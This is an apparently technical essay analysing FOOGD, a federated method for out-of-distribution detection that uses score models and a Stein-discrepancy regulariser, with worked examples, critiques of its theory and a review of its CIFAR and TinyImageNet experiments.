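‖s(z)‖ = ‖∇p(z)‖ / p(z),

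a low density in the denominator tends to make the norm large. For a single Gaussian with variance 1, the norm is simply the distance from the mean, so the rule refuses exactly the least likely inputs.

The rule becomes less reliable when the data have several clusters. Take an equal mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), two Gaussians with means −3 and 3 and variance 1. Its score is −z + 3 · tanh(3z), which gives these values:

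| Point z | Density | Score norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0044 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.0115 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 0.1995 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.1210 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.0270 | 2.00 |

A large norm is evidence that an input is unusual, but a small norm does not prove that the density is high. At 0 the density is 45 times lower than at the peaks, but the score is zero because the contributions of the two clusters cancel. At 4 the density is 27 times higher than at 0, yet the norm is 1. A threshold of 1.9 accepts about 95% of the data. It rejects inputs at 0.6 and 5 but accepts the input at 0, which is less likely than either.

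This blind spot covers only a narrow strip around 0 in one dimension, but it can be much wider with many features. Suppose there are 128 features, the clusters differ in one of them as above, and the other 127 follow a standard Gaussian. Ordinary inputs have a norm of about 11.3, and a threshold of about 12.5 accepts 95% of them. Inside the gap, the one informative feature adds at most 5 to a squared norm of around 127, which raises the norm to about 11.5, so the detector would accept more than 90% of inputs anywhere in the gap. If the clusters were much further apart, it would reject inputs in parts of the gap, but not at the midpoint.

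The same property helps with known classes that are rare. If one cluster holds 99% of the data and a distant one holds 1%, the density at the smaller peak is 99 times lower, but the score is zero at both peaks. If tuberculosis makes up 1% of all five hospitals' X-rays and forms its own cluster, a density threshold might refuse most of its cases, while a threshold on the score norm would treat them like any others.

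### Using several noise levels

Mahmood and colleagues noticed the problem in 2020 and addressed it by measuring the norm at several noise levels. Their toy distribution has ordinary data around 10, a sparse region around 30 and a small, separate cluster of outliers around 50. With σ = 0.1, points in the sparse region already have large norms, but points in the small cluster do not, because the cluster has its own peak. Noise with σ = 10 flattens that peak without reaching the ordinary data. At σ = 20, the blurred density rises from the small cluster towards the ordinary data, so points in the cluster have larger norms. But noise this strong also gives some of the ordinary data similar norms to the sparse region, so no single noise level works for all outliers.

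Their method therefore computes the norm at ten noise levels, from σ = 1 to 0.01, and combines the ten values into a vector. A second model learns which vectors are typical of the training data, for example by measuring the distance to the nearest training vectors. The detector rejects an input whose vector is unusual, even if each norm is small.

This matters in the mixture example, where the score at 0 is zero at every noise level by symmetry. With σ = 3, the two clusters merge and the blurred density peaks at 0. An ordinary input at 3 then lies on the slope of the merged peak, so its score has a norm of 0.09. Ordinary inputs near the original peaks therefore have a norm close to zero under weak noise and a larger one under strong noise, while the norm at the midpoint is zero in both cases.

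When Mahmood and colleagues trained a model on pictures of clothing, the norms at the lowest noise level were about the same for handwritten digits as for clothing, but the norms at ten levels combined separated them well. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as OUT, the method had an FPR95 of 4.1%. When trained on brain scans of children aged 9 to 11, it had an FPR95 of 0.2% for one-year-olds and 30.5% for six-year-olds, whose brains look more like those of the older children.

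All of these models ran on one machine and took images as input. FOOGD's rule uses a single norm, so it lacks this protection against misleading small values.

### Combining the scores of different clients

The server merges the score models as it does the classifiers, using FedAvg's weighted average. Liao and colleagues describe the result as an estimate of the global distribution, but whether it is one depends on exactly what the server averages.

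Suppose hospitals A and B have equal amounts of data, with features distributed as N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1) respectively. At a feature value z, their scores are −3 − z and 3 − z. Their average is −z, which is zero at the nearly empty midpoint and has size 3 at the centre of each hospital's data. A detector based on this average would accept inputs that neither hospital has seen and reject most ordinary patients' data.

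The reason is that averaging scores means averaging log densities. The function −z is the score of the geometric mean of the two densities, rescaled to integrate to 1, which here is N(0, 1). A geometric mean is high only where both densities are reasonably high. The pooled data follow the ordinary average of the densities, whose score is

s(z) = Σₖ rₖ(z) · sₖ(z),

where rₖ(z) is the probability that a feature vector at z came from client k. These weights change with z. At 3, nearly all the weight belongs to hospital B, so the score there is close to zero, as it should be.

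FedAvg, however, averages the score models' parameters, which for a neural network is different from averaging their outputs. The denoising loss is an average over examples, so the weighted sum of the clients' losses equals the loss on the pooled data. A network that minimises this sum outputs, at each noisy vector, the average target over all the originals, from any client, that could have produced that vector. This average automatically gives more weight to the client whose data are common there. If training succeeds, the shared network therefore learns the score of the pooled data, blurred by the noise.

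The MMD loss is a squared distance between two averages in the kernel's feature space. A weighted sum of squared distances to several points is smallest at their weighted mean, which here represents the pooled data. So although each client compares the generated features only with its own, the weighted sum of their losses favours samples that cover all the clients' data in the right proportions.

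### When local training pulls the score models apart

These results hold for the minimum of the summed loss, but FedAvg does not minimise that sum directly. FOOGD's clients make five passes over their own data in each round before the server averages the parameters. During these passes, hospital B's score model gets no examples near −3 and may lose what it learned there. This movement towards a client's own optimum is called client drift.

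A linear score model, s(z) = az + b, shows how much this can change. If both hospitals train until they reach their own optimum, hospital A ends with a = −1 and b = −3, and hospital B with a = −1 and b = 3. Averaging these parameters gives −z, the misleading average of the scores. Minimising the summed loss instead gives roughly −z/10 when the noise is weak. Neither line can represent two clusters, but the slope differs by a factor of ten depending on how long the clients train between exchanges.

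Liao and colleagues give a bound on how far the clients' parameters drift apart. The weighted average of their squared distances from the global parameters is at most

4η² (E − 1)² V²,

where η is the learning rate, E is the amount of local training between exchanges and V² is a bound on the average squared size of the gradients. Here E stands for a count, which the paper describes as local passes. But the proof counts single updates, and five passes over thousands of images contain many of them. The bound is zero for E = 1 and grows with the square of E − 1, so halving the learning rate roughly compensates for twice as much local training. It applies to the parameters and does not show how wrong the merged model's scores are.

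Drift is most likely to spoil the score model when clients hold very different classes, train for a long time between exchanges or use a high learning rate. A small network makes this worse because it has less capacity to represent every client's data at once. The feature extractor can also cause trouble because each client changes its own copy during local training, so by the end of a round the clients' score models describe slightly different features. The merged score model must then work with the merged extractor, whose features no client has trained on yet.

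### What the error bound leaves open

Liao and colleagues also give a bound on the error of the merged score model:

‖s(z) − ∇ log p(z)‖² ≤ vᵀv/σ² − E ‖∇ log p(z)‖² + (|D|/B) · C.

Here |D| is the total number of examples, B is the batch size and C is an upper limit on the MMD at the start of training.

The vector v is the noise from the denoising step, so vᵀv has an expected value of d, the number of features. The first term is therefore d/σ² on average, which is 12,800 for 128 features and σ = 0.1. If the 128-feature data follow a standard Gaussian, a model that has learned nothing and outputs zero everywhere has an average squared error of 128, while the first two terms of the bound total 12,672.

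The first term measures the randomness of the training targets. It would remain even if the model were perfect, and more data do not shrink it. The last term grows with the amount of data for a given batch size and C. Weaker noise brings the blurred density closer to the real one but also makes the bound larger.

The proof has further problems for non-IID data. It sets the merged model's score equal to the weighted average of the clients' scores, the same operation that gave −z for the two hospitals. It also assumes that the same parameters are optimal for every client. That would be true if all the clients had the same distribution, and could be nearly true if their features never overlapped and the network was large enough to fit each client's region separately. It would be false for hospitals that see the same diseases in different proportions, with features that overlap. The theorem therefore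 gives little reason to trust the detector on non-IID data, and the support for it comes from experiments.

### Is an unlikely input an unknown one?

Even a perfect density estimate might not separate known from unknown classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most detectors measure something related to, but different from, whether an input is out of distribution.

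Part of their argument is that a classifier learns the features that separate its own classes, and an unknown class may share those features. In one experiment, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and used dogs as the unknown class. The features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and a detector based on distance in feature space had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The same overlap would affect a score model trained on these features. For the hospitals, the fungal infection may resemble pneumonia in every feature that helps to separate pneumonia from the other three labels.

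Larger models reduce this overlap but do not remove it. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the features of known and unknown images, which a real detector could not do because it has no examples of unknown classes. Even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than five points below 100% on a difficult set of unknown classes. A non-linear classifier might have done better, so this gap is not a strict limit for every detector.

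Features that do not help separate known from unknown images also make detection harder. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best separated the two, the AUROC of the distance-based detector rose by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for one OUT dataset made detection worse on others. The score norm weights all directions equally, so a difference in a few of them can be masked by the rest, as it was in the example with 128 features.

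Their other argument applies to any detector that estimates density. The hospital needs the probability that a given X-ray shows an unknown disease. By Bayes' rule, this depends on the ratio of the density of unknown inputs to the density of known inputs at that image, and a model of the known data estimates only the density of known inputs.

In Li and colleagues' example, known data follow N(0, 1) and unknown data follow N(2, 1). The exact density of the known data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, so −2 and 2 rank equally, although −2 is almost certainly known. Its AUROC is 85.5%. A badly wrong model that places the known data far to the left ranks larger values as more likely to be unknown, and its AUROC is 92.1%, the best possible. The score norm gives the same rankings here, because for a Gaussian with fixed variance it increases with distance from the mean.

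The wrong model does better only because the unknown data happen to lie to the right. Without information about unknown classes, there is no basis for choosing that model, and refusing low-density inputs is a reasonable default. This amounts to assuming that unknown inputs are spread evenly over the feature space, but what counts as even depends on how the features are measured. If the extractor multiplied one feature by ten and the classifier divided its weights for that feature by ten, all predictions would stay the same, but that feature's part of the score would shrink to a tenth.

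The experiments support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture to the features of an image classifier and then made the fit progressively worse, and detection improved at every step. They also tested a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise, much as FOOGD's score model does. It did fairly well on images of plants and animals but failed badly on photographs of textures. This test used the model's denoising error on images, whereas FOOGD uses a score norm on features, so it is only indirect evidence about FOOGD. FOOGD's insensitivity to λₘ fits the pattern better.

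Some researchers prefer to ask whether an input is typical of the data. In a standard Gaussian with 128 features, the density is highest at the centre, yet nearly all samples lie about 11.3 units away from it. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) describes the norm of the score as a measure of typicality. But FOOGD rejects only inputs with large norms, so it would accept an input at the centre, where the norm is zero, while a test of typicality would also treat a norm far below 11.3 as suspicious. Li and colleagues reply that typicality also involves an arbitrary choice, because an input at the centre is unusual in its distance from the origin but ordinary in the average of its features.

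Density can also change for reasons unrelated to unknown classes, such as a new scanner. Viviers and colleagues use generative models to detect covariate shift, including noise and other corruptions in CIFAR-10 images. FOOGD is less likely to react to such changes because it works on features, and a separate regulariser trains the feature extractor to remove differences in appearance.

The detector still did better than the maximum softmax probability in Liao and colleagues' experiments. But success on one set of unknown classes is weak evidence of success on another, because the result depends on where the unknown inputs fall in the feature space.

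### Costs and privacy

The detector requires each client to train a second network, the score model, and exchange it with the server in every round. Most of the additional computation comes from generating samples, since each batch requires T sequential runs of the score model and training has to backpropagate through them. After training, checking an input takes little computation because it requires only one run of the score model, on features that the classifier has already computed.

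The score model also creates a privacy risk, because anyone who obtains hospital B's model can use Langevin sampling to generate features like those of its patients. The server receives this model before averaging, so it could generate such features, label them with the shared classifier, and estimate how common tuberculosis is at hospital B. The other hospitals receive only the averaged model, but they can sample from that too.

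Liao and colleagues consider the privacy risk comparable to that of existing federated methods for non-IID data and OOD shifts. They think the main exposure comes from exchanging parameters in general, and that reconstructing the original data from scores of features would be extremely difficult. They plan to add protections such as differential privacy, which limits how much the trained model can reveal about any single record, usually by adding noise during training.

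They do not test this judgement with an attack. The judgement is plausible for images, because the extractor discards much of what a reconstruction would need. But an attacker could learn something sensitive, such as a hospital's mix of diseases, without reconstructing an X-ray. At a hospital with few patients, the score model might fit individual records closely enough to reveal whether a particular patient's image was in the training data. Differential privacy would reduce that risk, but its noise would blur the small clusters of rare diseases that the detector needs to recognise as known. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined parameters, would hide each hospital's own score model without adding noise. It is compatible with FOOGD because the server needs only the weighted average, but the merged model would still generate features from the pooled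 data.

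## FOOGD's regulariser: keeping features stable when inputs change appearance

FOOGD's classifier and detector both depend on the features that the extractor computes for an image. If the features of known classes follow N(0, 1), a threshold of 1.96 on the score norm accepts 95% of them. If a new scanner then shifts the features of similar patients up by 2, the detector rejects about 52% of their X-rays, and the classifier must label the rest from features that were rare in training. FOOGD's regulariser, which Liao and colleagues call SAG (Stein augmented generalisation), is an extra term in the training loss meant to keep features from moving when only an image's appearance changes.

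### Four other federated approaches

*FedSR* (Nguyen, Torr and Lim, 2022) limits how much information the features can hold by adding two terms to the loss. The first penalises the squared length of the feature vector, which draws all clients' features towards zero. For the second, the extractor outputs a Gaussian distribution over features instead of a single vector, and the loss penalises its distance from a reference Gaussian for the image's class. The clients train one set of reference Gaussians together, so pneumonia features from different hospitals move towards the same Gaussian without any exchange of data. FedSR was tested on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. When three clients held one style each and the model was tested on the fourth, FedSR averaged 83.7% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for FedAvg. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that features which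 are stable across the training clients may not be stable on an unseen one.

FedIIR compares gradients instead of features. A model that recognises camels by the desert behind them will fail on a camel in a field, and a client whose camels stand in fields will push its parameters in a different direction. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Federated Learning via Implicit Invariant Relationships*, therefore add a penalty to each client's loss,

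(γ/2) · ‖∇R_c − ∇R‖²,

where ∇R_c is the gradient of client c's loss with respect to the classifier's parameters, ∇R is the average of these gradients over the round's clients, and γ sets the strength. They show that if two clients each take one gradient step from the shared classifier, the gap between their predictions is roughly bounded by a multiple of the gap between their gradients. They expect the model to generalise to new clients whose distribution is an affine combination of the training clients' distributions, meaning a weighted sum with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative. Such a sum is zero wherever all the training distributions are zero, so the result does not cover images unlike any that a client has seen. Later methods also match gradients. Wei and Han (2024), in *Multi-Source Collaborative Gradient Discrepancy Minimization for Federated Domain Generalization*, match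 them between original and augmented images as well as between clients, and Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Domain Generalization with Data-free On-server Matching Gradient*, do the matching on the server.

FedICON, the method of Tan and colleagues, uses contrastive learning, which trains an extractor by comparing images with each other. Each client makes two altered copies of every image. For an image x and another image p of the same class, it minimises

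−log [ exp(z(x)·z(p)/τ) / Σ exp(z(x)·z(a)/τ) ],

where the sum runs over all the other images and τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss falls when images of one class have similar features and images of different classes do not. Once the model is in use, each client continues training on its unlabelled inputs and treats only the two copies of the same image as a match. On corrupted images of digits from five datasets, FedICON reached 62.2%, compared with 55.0% for FedAvg. Liao and colleagues object that it depends on the images a client has for comparison and makes no use of the global distribution. A hospital without tuberculosis patients, for example, has no such images to separate from pneumonia.

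FedTHE adjusts the classifier but not the features. Jiang and Lin (2022), in *Test-Time Robust Personalization for Federated Learning*, combine a shared and a personal classifier, much as FedRoD does, but choose the weight between them separately for each test image. Because test images have no labels, they choose it by minimising a mixture of two losses. One is the entropy of the prediction, which is low when a single class has most of the probability. The other gives more weight to the personal classifier if the features of recent inputs resemble the client's average, and to the shared one if they resemble the average over all clients. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1, FedTHE classified 57.1% of images from other clients correctly, compared with 27.4% for FedRoD. On corrupted images the two were nearly equal, at 81.6% and 81.7%. FedTHE therefore helps mainly when the mix of classes changes. Lowering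 the entropy can also make the model more confident on unknown classes, which would weaken a detector based on the top probability.

### Fourier augmentation

SAG first creates a second version of each training image with a different appearance, using a Fourier augmentation method that Xu and colleagues published in 2021. The Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). For instance, a row of four pixels with brightness 10, 12, 10 and 8 has an average of 10 and one wave of amplitude 2 that peaks at the second pixel. If a new scanner doubles the contrast, the row becomes 10, 14, 10 and 6, so the amplitude rises to 4 but the peak stays at the second pixel.

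The usual form of the augmentation keeps an image's phases and blends its amplitudes with those of another image. Averaging the amplitudes 2 and 4 turns the original row into 10, 13, 10 and 7. The phases largely determine outlines, such as the edges of a lung, while the amplitudes carry much of the contrast and style. *Reducing Spurious Correlation for Federated Domain Generalization* (2024) calls this blending a powerful and widely used method for generalising to new domains.

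In a federation, the other image would normally have to come from the same client. FedDG, an earlier method for medical images, let clients exchange data in this frequency form. Nguyen and colleagues regard this as a form of data leakage in the FedSR paper. FOOGD's clients exchange only parameters, so a hospital with one scanner could blend only the contrasts that scanner produces. *FedAlign* (2025) similarly notes that limited variety within each client can make it harder to align features.

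### The Stein identity

SAG then has to check whether the augmented features follow the same distribution as the original ones. It has the score model from FOOGD's detector for the original features, but only a batch of samples for the augmented ones.

Let p be the density of the original features, s its score function and q the density of the augmented features. In one dimension, the Stein operator turns a smooth function φ into

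Aφ(z) = φ(z) · s(z) + φ′(z).

Aφ(z) averages to zero if z follows p, which is the Stein identity. Since s = p′/p, multiplying Aφ by p gives φp′ + φ′p, the derivative of φp. Its integral, which is the average of Aφ(z), is the difference between the values of φp at the two ends of the line, and both are zero as long as φ does not grow too fast.

For p = N(0, 1), the score is −z. With φ(z) = z, the operator gives 1 − z², which averages to zero under p because z² has mean 1. If the features follow N(μ, 1) instead, the average is −μ², which is nonzero whenever their mean differs from p's.

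A single function can miss some differences. For example, with φ(z) = 1, the operator gives −z, whose average stays the same when only the spread changes. The kernelised Stein discrepancy (KSD) therefore uses a family of functions, defined by a kernel k, and takes the largest squared average that any function of unit size in the family produces.

### Removing the unknown score

Let s_q be the score of the augmented features. The Stein identity also holds for q with its own score, so subtracting it changes nothing:

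E[φ(z) · s(z) + φ′(z)] = E[φ(z) · (s(z) − s_q(z))],

where z follows q. The largest squared average over the family is then

KSD = E[(s(z) − s_q(z)) · k(z, z′) · (s(z′) − s_q(z′))],

where z and z′ are two independent augmented features. The discrepancy is zero if the two scores agree, but computing it this way would require a second score model for s_q.

A further use of the Stein identity removes this requirement. For any suitable function h, the average of −s_q(z) · h(z) equals the average of h′(z). Each factor of −s_q can therefore be exchanged for a derivative, which leaves

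KSD = E[ s(z) · s(z′) · k + s(z) · ∂k/∂z′ + s(z′) · ∂k/∂z + ∂²k/∂z∂z′ ].

This contains only the kernel and the score of the original features, so a client can estimate it from a batch of augmented features. With many features, the products become dot products and the last term becomes a sum over the features. In the body of the FOOGD paper, the gradient in the third term is taken with respect to the wrong vector, but the appendix gives the correct version.

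### KSD and squared distance

A simpler regulariser would penalise the squared distance between each image's original and augmented features. The two measures behave differently even in one dimension. Let the score model be exact for N(0, 1) and let k(z, z′) = exp(−(z − z′)²/2). The expression inside the average is then

k(z, z′) · (1 + z · z′ − 2(z − z′)²).

If the augmented features follow N(μ, 1), the two scores differ by μ everywhere. The kernel averages 1/√3, so KSD is 0.577μ². These are the results for this and other cases:

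| Original features | Augmented features | KSD | Mean squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | same as the originals | 0 | 0 |
| N(0, 1) | moved up by 0.5 | 0.144 | 0.25 |
| N(0, 1) | moved up by 2 | 2.31 | 4 |
| N(0, 1) | all at 0 | 1 | 1 |
| all at 0 | all at 0 | 1 | 0 |
| N(0, 1) | signs reversed | 0 | 4 |

Liao and colleagues reject the squared distance because it can lead to collapse, in which the extractor gives different images the same features. If every image is at 0, the squared distance is zero, its minimum, but KSD is 1, even though 0 is the densest point of the original distribution. Updating the score model cannot bring KSD below 1 for collapsed features, because at any point c their KSD is s(c)² + 1. Because of the kernel's derivatives, spreading the features out lowers KSD. If half of the augmented features move from 0 to −1 and the other half to 1, KSD falls to 0.46.

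The cross-entropy loss already prevents all features from collapsing to a single point, since a classifier cannot separate cats from dogs if their features are identical. But it still allows all cats to collapse to one point and all dogs to another. Such features would be good enough for classification, but they would leave the score model little to learn about the variation within each class. KSD's advantage over squared distance may therefore matter more for FOOGD's detector than for its classifier.

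### How training uses KSD

The extractor and the classifier minimise

cross-entropy + λₐ · KSD,

with λₐ = 0.05 in the main experiments. Once the client has updated the score model on a batch, it augments the images and runs both versions through the extractor. It computes the cross-entropy from the original features and KSD from the augmented ones, and then updates the extractor. Both versions pass through the same extractor, so the update moves the original features too, and the score model has to catch up in the next batch.

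Each client receives the merged score model at the start of a round. Liao and colleagues expect this model to keep features consistent between clients and even to give new clients a head start. However, a client's data can differ from the pooled data for good reasons. Suppose hospitals A and B have equal amounts of data, with features that follow N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1) because they treat different diseases. Even without augmentation, hospital A's features have a KSD of about 0.14 when measured against the exact score of the pooled data, roughly the same as for a shift of 0.5. The regulariser would push hospital A's features towards those of diseases it does not treat. Local training reduces this pressure by moving the score model towards the client's own data, but it also weakens the link to the other clients.

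### When augmented cats land among dogs

KSD compares two whole distributions without matching each augmented image to its original, so it can miss the error in the last row of the table. If cats have negative features and dogs have positive ones, reversing the signs of the augmented features puts every augmented cat among the dogs and vice versa. KSD is still zero, although the squared distance would be large. The cross-entropy would not change either, because the published loss applies it only to the original features.

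KSD can also miss a mismatch between the distributions themselves. In the mixture from the discussion of FOOGD's detector, half of the original features lie around −3 (cats) and half around 3 (dogs). If all augmented images, cats included, land around 3, KSD is only about 0.0001, less than for a shift of 0.02 in the single-cluster example. The score depends on the shape of the density near each point and hardly at all on how much of the data each distant cluster holds. This insensitivity helps in federated learning because the regulariser does not penalise a client for lacking a class whose features lie far from those of its own classes.

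The loss can even move features in the wrong direction. Suppose the augmented features match the mixture except for a small, tight group of cats that is at a point x and should move to −3. The group's contribution to KSD is proportional to s(x)² + 1, so training moves the group to where the score is closer to zero. A group at x = 0.7 moves towards the dogs at 3, and one at x = 0.5 moves towards 0, the nearly empty midpoint that FOOGD's detector would accept.

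A short bound shows what the regulariser leaves out. If the features of an image determine its class within each version of the data, then

error on augmented images ≤ error on originals + D + M.

D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two feature distributions assign to any region. M is the share of augmented images whose class differs from that of original images with the same features. The bound holds because a classifier can mislabel an augmented image only if its prediction differs from the class of originals with the same features, or if that class is wrong for the augmented image. The probability of the first case is at most the error on originals plus D. Cross-entropy reduces the error on originals and KSD is meant to reduce D, but neither directly reduces M. When the signs are reversed, the error on originals can be near zero and D is zero, but M is 1.

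*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) defines invariance in a way that would expose this failure. Its measure is how much can be learned from the features about the environment, such as the hospital or scanner, once the class is known. If the original and augmented images count as two environments, features with reversed signs fail this test, because a cat image with dog-like features must be an augmented one. The paper also requires features to be informative about the class, since an extractor that outputs zero for every image is perfectly invariant but useless.

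They also prove that invariant features are not enough when a hidden factor affects both the inputs and the labels and varies between environments. A referral hospital, for instance, may receive patients for whom the same X-ray shadow more often means tuberculosis than elsewhere. Removing all hospital-specific information from the features then makes predictions worse, because the best prediction uses a relationship specific to that hospital. In *Causality Inspired Federated Learning for OOD Generalization*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) raise the related objection that a global extractor in federated methods typically keeps only the causal features that all clients share and discards others that could help on new data.

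A complete swap of cats and dogs is unlikely. An augmented image of a cat still looks like a cat, and the same extractor processes both versions, so the features of most pairs probably start close together. In the ablation by Liao and colleagues, adding SAG raised accuracy on brightened images in every setting, which would be surprising if SAG regularly mixed up the classes. The risk is greater for images near the boundary between two classes.

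A simple remedy is to apply the cross-entropy to the augmented images too, since a client knows the class of every image it augments. This would reduce the error on those images directly. FedSR's training already does this with cropped, recoloured and greyscale images. Its reference Gaussian for each class also penalises a cat image whose features move to the dogs' cluster.

### Shifts that the augmentation does not cover

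SAG trains the extractor to ignore the changes the augmentation produces. Changing an image's contrast or applying a Gaussian blur alters the amplitudes of its waves but not their phases. Random noise alters both, and a patient standing at a different angle changes the outlines in the image.

A linear extractor shows why this matters. Suppose that

feature = content + β · contrast + γ · noise.

The augmentation varies contrast but not noise, so KSD pushes β towards zero without pushing γ down. If γ = 1 and a new scanner adds two units of noise, the features move up by 2, and the detector rejects about half of the known cases, just as it would without the regulariser. A deep network might gain some resistance to noise from training on contrast, but the loss does not require it. Brightened images are a mild test of the regulariser, because brightness is one of the properties that amplitudes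 control.

Natural changes can be much harder for classifiers to handle than artificial ones. Jiang and Lin trained federated models on small versions of ImageNet photographs and tested FedTHE on several variants of the dataset. Its accuracy was 86.6% on ordinary test images, 59.6% on drawings and other renditions, and 25.3% on newly collected photographs. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers find them difficult, it reached 6.8%, and none of the seven methods tested exceeded 9%. None of these methods used SAG, but the results show that good accuracy on one kind of test image does not guarantee good accuracy on another.

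### Could the regulariser draw in unknown classes?

SAG uses no OUT images in training, but it changes the extractor that will later process them. Whether this helps or harms detection depends on how the unknown class differs from the known ones.

In the linear example without noise, suppose content and contrast each have variance 1 among known images. With β = 1, the features of known classes follow N(0, 2). An unknown class that differs by 3 units, in either content or contrast, follows N(3, 2), and a detector that accepts 95% of known images rejects 56% of the unknown ones. If SAG reduces β to zero, the features of known classes follow N(0, 1). The detector then rejects 85% of images from an unknown class that differs in content, because contrast no longer adds variance to the features. If the unknown class differs only in contrast, the detector rejects just 5% of its images, because their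 features now have the same distribution as those of known images.

In the ablation by Liao and colleagues, adding SAG lowered FPR95 on both CIFAR datasets at all three values of α, by 0.7 to 4.8 points. This was the favourable case because the OUT images were photographs of scenes, which differ from the CIFAR classes in outline as well as style. A fungal infection is a harder case. If it differs from pneumonia mainly in the fine texture of the lung, much of that difference may lie in the amplitudes of the shortest waves, which the augmentation trains the extractor to ignore.

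## FOOGD's experiments: what improved and what was not measured

In experiments published in 2024, Liao and colleagues found that adding FOOGD improved both classification and detection in every setting they tried. However, they measured the two on different images, and some of their comparisons are less well controlled than they appear.

### The setup

Liao and colleagues took the known classes from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Their IN-C data were test images with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. They used 19 kinds of corruption for the two CIFAR datasets and 15 for TinyImageNet. The OUT images came from five datasets: house numbers (SVHN), textures, and three scene collections (iSUN, LSUN-C and LSUN-R). Ten clients took part in every round, each making five passes over its data. All results are averages over three random seeds.

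FOOGD's experiments divided each class among the clients by a Dirichlet split, with α set to 0.1, 0.5 or 5. With ten clients, two random images of the same class go to the same client with an average probability of (α + 1) / (10α + 1). This is 55% for α = 0.1, 25% for α = 0.5 and 12% for α = 5, compared with 10% for an even split. The IN and IN-C test images followed the same proportions as the training images, so each client was tested on its own mix of classes. Every client had the same OUT images.

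FOOGD can be combined with different federated methods, and the experiments add it to FedAvg and to FedRoD, which gives each client a personal classifier. These are the changes in per cent, with brightened images as IN-C and LSUN-C as OUT:

| Dataset | IN-C accuracy, FedAvg | FPR95, FedAvg | IN-C accuracy, FedRoD | FPR95, FedRoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | 65.44 → 73.71 | 83.41 → 35.32 | 89.90 → 92.74 | 47.97 → 32.99 |
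| CIFAR-10, α = 0.5 | 83.72 → 87.26 | 43.70 → 17.78 | 87.70 → 90.16 | 37.03 → 25.51 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 5 | 85.08 → 88.25 | 38.24 → 12.02 | 86.26 → 88.62 | 36.13 → 18.91 |
| CIFAR-100, α = 0.1 | 47.54 → 51.69 | 78.35 → 36.40 | 69.26 → 75.70 | 66.34 → 58.81 |
| CIFAR-100, α = 0.5 | 54.62 → 59.91 | 72.84 → 55.70 | 61.28 → 68.23 | 70.13 → 45.19 |
| CIFAR-100, α = 5 | 56.72 → 64.18 | 72.68 → 57.70 | 55.80 → 62.56 | 74.86 → 65.18 |
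| TinyImageNet | 15.18 → 31.16 | 69.22 → 22.17 | 30.51 → 37.26 | 68.55 → 47.26 |

Most of these changes are much larger than the variation between seeds, which was typically around one point on the CIFAR datasets. Accuracy on ordinary images also rose, for example from 68.03% to 75.09% for FedAvg on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1.

Uneven data across clients affected the detector differently on the two CIFAR datasets. With FedAvg on CIFAR-10, FOOGD's FPR95 was lowest when the clients' data were most alike, as expected if client drift degrades the merged score model. On CIFAR-100, it was lowest when the clients' data differed most, which Liao and colleagues do not explain.

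### Why personal classifiers do best on uneven data

FedRoD's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell from 91.15% at α = 0.1 to 87.69% at α = 5, while FedAvg's rose from 68.03% to 86.50%.

Uneven data make the task easier for a personal classifier. Suppose 80% of the X-rays at one hospital show pneumonia, in both training and testing. A classifier that always answered "pneumonia" would be right 80% of the time. A personal classifier learns such proportions and uses them when an image is unclear. It doesn't have this advantage if every class is about equally common at every client.

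FedRoD's 92.74% accuracy with FOOGD therefore applies to clients whose images become brighter while their mix of classes stays the same. The accuracy would probably be much lower if the mix changed too. FedRoD's accuracy was much lower when Jiang and Lin tested it on other clients' images.

### FedLN, FedATOL and signs of a conflict

Two of the nine baselines are detection methods from centralised machine learning that Liao and colleagues adapted by training them with FedAvg. FedLN uses LogitNorm, which scales the vector of class scores to a constant length before computing the cross-entropy. Without this scaling, a classifier can lower its loss on images it already gets right by making all its scores larger, which also makes it overconfident on unfamiliar images. FedATOL uses ATOL, which generates artificial outliers from random vectors and also trains the model to detect them.

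On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1, FedATOL lowered FPR95 from FedAvg's 83.41% to 49.50%, but accuracy fell from 68.03% to 55.93% on ordinary images and from 65.44% to 54.44% on brightened ones. The same trade-off occurred on CIFAR-100 with α = 0.1 and on TinyImageNet. Training a federated classifier for detection can therefore make it worse at classification. This may be because a client with few classes generates outliers resembling classes that only other clients have, which makes the shared model worse at recognising those classes.

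The conflict between detection and accuracy disappeared when the CIFAR-10 data were split more evenly. At α = 5, FedATOL had an FPR95 of 19.66%, and its accuracy on brightened images was 88.28%, practically the same as the 88.25% of FedAvg with FOOGD. Even at α = 0.1, FedLN improved on both the accuracy and the FPR95 of FedAvg, reaching 75.24% and 56.14%. The loss of accuracy thus seems to depend on the method and on how the data are split.

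Liao and colleagues see another sign of conflict in personalisation, writing that personalised methods generally classify better but detect worse than methods with a single shared model. Their own figures for the most direct comparison contradict this, since FedRoD had a lower FPR95 than FedAvg in six of the seven settings. The claim fits better when FOOGD is added to both methods, because FedAvg then had the lower FPR95 in five of the seven. On TinyImageNet, FedAvg's FPR95 was 22.17% and FedRoD's was 47.26%, although FedRoD was more accurate. FOOGD's detector uses only the features, not the classifier's output, so the personal classifier cannot be the direct cause. The difference probably comes from FedRoD's balanced loss, which trains a different feature extractor.

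### What each part of FOOGD contributes

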